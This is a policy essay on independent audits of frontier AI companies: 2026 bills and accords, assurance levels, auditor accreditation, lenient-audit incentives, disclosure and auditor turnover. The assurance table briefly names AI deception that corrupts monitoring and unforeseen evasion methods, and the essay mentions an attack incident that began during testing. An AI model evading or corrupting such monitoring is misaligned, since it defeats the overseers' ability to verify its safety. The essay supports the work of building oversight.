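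The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a promise by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it, so a company that refuses an auditor's request risks only its reputation.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit or review |
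|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature | Every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed; auditors must register by 2029 | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, with changes under way | Compulsory for the largest developers |
| American AI Security Act | In committee | Government review before release |
| White House accord | Signed, but not enforceable | Promised by six companies |

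Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. Gottheimer argues that outside testers have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the agency ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway, so understaffing at the NSA could lead to models being released before their reviews were finished.

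A law can also give auditors access to the wrong systems or incidents. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a dangerous system, but it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. An audit law with similar limits would not cover the kind of incident that has worried lawmakers most.

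Lawmakers also have to decide what an auditor may see. California's expert group, which reported in November, wants auditors to have "sufficient access to the models", as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* summarises it. That could mean anything from using a chat window to inspecting the model's activations, and it does not mention access to engineers. More than 200 researchers and evaluators made a more specific request in a letter described by Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. They want several evaluation groups to have the same access as a company's own safety staff.

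### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues connect access to how far anyone can trust the result. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, with and without safeguards; some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
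| 2, moderate | Months or more | Samples of training logs; past incidents; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus checks on hardware and inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

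At the first level, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. If the company misunderstands its own system, the auditors may repeat the misunderstanding with an outsider's authority. At the second level, they rerun some of the company's tests and compare its written rules with what staff do. This kind of audit could have caught AccComp's accountants sending reports they had not read.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought Level 2 would become possible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting their secrets and agreed on methods. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible at the time. With large investments, the group thought Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

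Audits at the higher levels are difficult in large part because the auditor has to know that the company has left out nothing important. A small action can invalidate the auditor's conclusion, such as an employee switching off one safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors would need reliable records of how the company had used all its computing power, because a secret training run would otherwise be hard to detect.

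The evaluators who worked inside AI companies in 2026 had some of the access that level 2 requires, including staff interviews and internal data. None had the right to examine whatever they chose, which level 3 requires. OpenAI's agreements, for instance, limit its assessors to agreed subjects.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain, but even the highest is small compared with a leading developer's revenue. Finding enough skilled people seems likely to be harder than finding the money.

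### Findings that expire

An audit finding usually depends on details that a company can change in an afternoon. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack after testing it with a certain filter and without internet access. If the company then connects the model to the internet, the finding may no longer be true, even though the model has not changed.

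Brundage and colleagues want every certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If any of these changes materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until an auditor completed a new review. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would monitor the settings that change from day to day.

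A written list of conditions would also help to preserve knowledge. A new auditor could see what her predecessor had assumed, and an engineer would have a warning before changing something the safety case relied on. But nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be before a certificate has to be renewed. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on renewals, and if it is too high, an important change could pass unnoticed. The list would also leave out any assumption the auditor didn't know she was making, just as the makers of Fogbank would not have listed the impurity because they didn't know the material depended on it.

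### Who may call themselves an auditor

California's two laws divide auditors into two tiers. AB 1405 creates a register that every auditor of legally required controls must join by January 2029. To register, a firm lists its certifications, the laws it audits against and its standard procedure. It may not check its own earlier work, or assign anyone who worked for the client in the past 12 months and was responsible there for the subject of the audit. These rules deal mainly with independence, so a firm with no conflicts of interest and a well-written procedure could apparently join without proving that it understands large language models.

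SB 813 adds a voluntary tier for "independent verification organisations", which must show the state their expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable measures. The state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the register, in May and December of that year. If a developer is sued over harm caused by its model, having had an audit under SB 813 will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome, which gives companies a modest reason to volunteer.

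Governor Gavin Newsom also asked four experts how to strengthen the state's rules. Their November report recommends compulsory outside checks throughout a model's training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under further recommendations listed in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lost its independence or technical expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. None of these recommendations is law, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December.

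Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed test of competence. Individual auditors would earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, then add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or information security. Organisations would qualify through their certified staff and quality-control systems. People without certificates could still do specific technical jobs on an audit, which would give them a way to learn. They suggest recruiting academic researchers and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills.

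This would help with the blind spots that auditors may share if they all come from the same few companies. It might also slow the work down. AI methods change quickly, and an examination written in January could be out of date by the end of the year, so the endorsements would need to expire, as the findings do.

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees American company auditors. It would inspect audits, withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work, and set standards subject to government approval. Because it would not be a government agency, it could pay more than the civil service. To make it hard for any one government or industry to control the body, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

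It could, for example, have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first. This would catch errors and show whether outsiders could follow the first team's notes.

### Whether competing auditors would sell leniency

Both the California laws and the FRONTIER Act rely on private auditors whom a government registers or licenses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, supports a version in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to verify them. Developers who volunteered would gain some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield, who was one of California's four experts, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar idea in 2023.

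In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that these organisations would compete on speed and low cost. A developer choosing between two licensed auditors has little reason to pick the stricter one. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which the government also recognised. An agency that refused to give an inflated rating lost business immediately, while penalties for giving one came years later, if at all. More recently, the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of just $745,000.

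In many markets, customers would object to weak checks. Someone who buys a building wants it to meet the fire code because she could be inside during a fire. Scholl doubts that buyers of AI would be as careful, since much of the harm could fall on other people. Some buyers might even take a lenient auditor as a sign that the developer was concentrating on useful features.

According to Scholl, Freedman argues that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. CAISI's experience in 2026 gives this some support. The White House reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations, and it would have been harder to impose that on a dozen private bodies. Freedman's scheme also penalises leniency, since a verifier whose clients miss the government's safety targets could lose its licence.

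Scholl's argument about incentives is stronger. The threat of losing a licence works only if the government discovers bad audits before a disaster and is willing to lose an auditor. Governments have been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms because so few exist, and there are even fewer AI auditors. Freedman's scheme would also be weakest against rare catastrophes, because a careless auditor might go years without a client missing a target.

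Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for an easy one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to lead to better safety tests. But a regulator could assign auditors at random and still reward the best, as the researchers in Gujarat did by paying more for accurate readings. An AI regulator could mix a few models with planted faults into the real assignments and give more work to the auditors who find the faults. This would reward only the ability to find faults that somebody already knows how to plant, but it would give auditors something to compete on besides price.

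Who pays auditors is a separate problem. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternative sources of payment like this by the end of 2026, and would require one at level 3. But although METR takes no payment for its assessments, Rif Saurous, who works there, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

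### What the public may read

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that some audit details, such as a working method of attack, should stay secret. They disagree about who should decide what to remove and who should see the rest.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator. Other staff and officials could see a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator, or later a standards body, would settle disputes over redactions.

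The 200 researchers and evaluators want evaluators to have full editorial control. Siegel-Singh adds that evaluators should share their results, because a short summary would not let others judge the quality of the work. Companies reply that details could help competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. As a compromise, California's experts proposed that regulators receive the auditors' findings unredacted.

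AB 1405 sets out what an audit report must contain, including its limitations and how the company should fix any faults. Mondaq mentions no duty to publish the report. Organisations in the voluntary tier will report to the state and its legislature each year, but these reports will cover their methods, funding and governance, so the audit findings could stay private.

Preserving knowledge depends more on keeping a complete copy of an audit report outside the company than on letting everybody read it now. A regulator holding the full report could give it to the next team of auditors, who would learn little from a public summary. Publication matters more for keeping auditors honest, because outsiders can find mistakes that a regulator has no time to look for. A law could serve both purposes by requiring auditors to deposit the full report immediately and publish most of it after a few years,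 when the commercial secrets are out of date. Anything that could still help an attacker would stay confidential.

### How many auditors a body really has

A regulator could receive every report and still lack people who understand them. Outside experts have strong reasons to join AI companies. Hashim notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that median pay for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics ranges from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He thinks access may be even more tempting than money. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the auditing paper with Brundage, joined OpenAI in June 2026 and wrote that nobody can witness the frontier of AI without "going in".

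Such departures reduce the number of effective auditors even if an audit body fills every vacancy immediately. Suppose it has 40 posts and each recruit needs nine months to become effective. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, the body hires ten people a year, and an average of 7.5 staff are still learning at any time (10 × 0.75), which leaves 32.5 effective auditors. If half leave, 15 are still learning and 25 are effective.

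The body could make up the difference by hiring more people. If half its staff left each year, it would need 52 posts to have 32.5 effective auditors, and it would have to find 26 good recruits a year instead of ten. The last column of the table assumes that nobody leaves during training and that all trained staff are equally likely to leave.

| Posts | Share leaving each year | Recruits a year | Effective auditors | Staff with over two years' service |
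|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A quarter | 10 | 32.5 | 22 |
| 40 | Half | 20 | 25 | 9 |
| 52 | Half | 26 | 32.5 | 12 |

At $250,000 for each post, the 12 extra posts would cost $3 million a year. The body could instead use that money to spend up to $75,000 more a year on each of its original 40 staff. If that persuaded enough of them to stay, it would have as many effective auditors and nearly twice as many who remembered the work of two years earlier. It might not persuade them, because an AI company could still offer more, and some people leave for better access or more interesting work.

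Better training could also help. If recruits became useful in four and a half months instead of nine, the body would have 32.5 effective auditors even with half its staff leaving each year. It would still have only about 12 people with more than two years' service, so it would depend heavily on its records. The example also leaves out the time that experienced staff spend teaching. This makes the body with high turnover look better than it should, because it has twice as many recruits to train and fewer experienced staff to train them.

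According to Vedomosti, the bill that Obernolte hopes to pass would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That would pay for up to 400 specialists at $250,000 each, though computing power would take a large share. Three years of funding is also short for someone choosing a career. California's experts propose a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service. It would pay for auditors' staff only if the state changed the plan.

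Private audit groups face the same uncertainty. When Brundage's institute, AVERI, launched to promote audits of frontier AI, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies.

### The need that no rule meets

A rule or bill at least partly addresses each of the other needs. The AI Act requires developers to document the reasons for key choices, AB 1405 makes auditors keep their files, SB 315 provides for regular audits, and SB 813 calls for some auditors to prove their expertise. None of these measures requires an audit body to remain able to do its work after its experienced people leave.

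California's proposed licence comes closest to keeping auditors able to understand AI, since the state could revoke it from an auditor that no longer had enough technical expertise. But the state would be acting after the knowledge was already gone. The annual reports under SB 813 could give an earlier warning if the state also required them to include staff turnover and the number of people who can still explain each past audit.

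A regulator could also test this directly when a licence came up for renewal. It would choose an audit from two or three years earlier and ask staff who had not worked on it to repeat part of it from the files, using the same version of the model. The staff would then explain why the original team had reached its conclusions and which still held. The developer would have to keep the old model and the software to run it, which no rule described here clearly requires. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, but that promise does not bind other developers.
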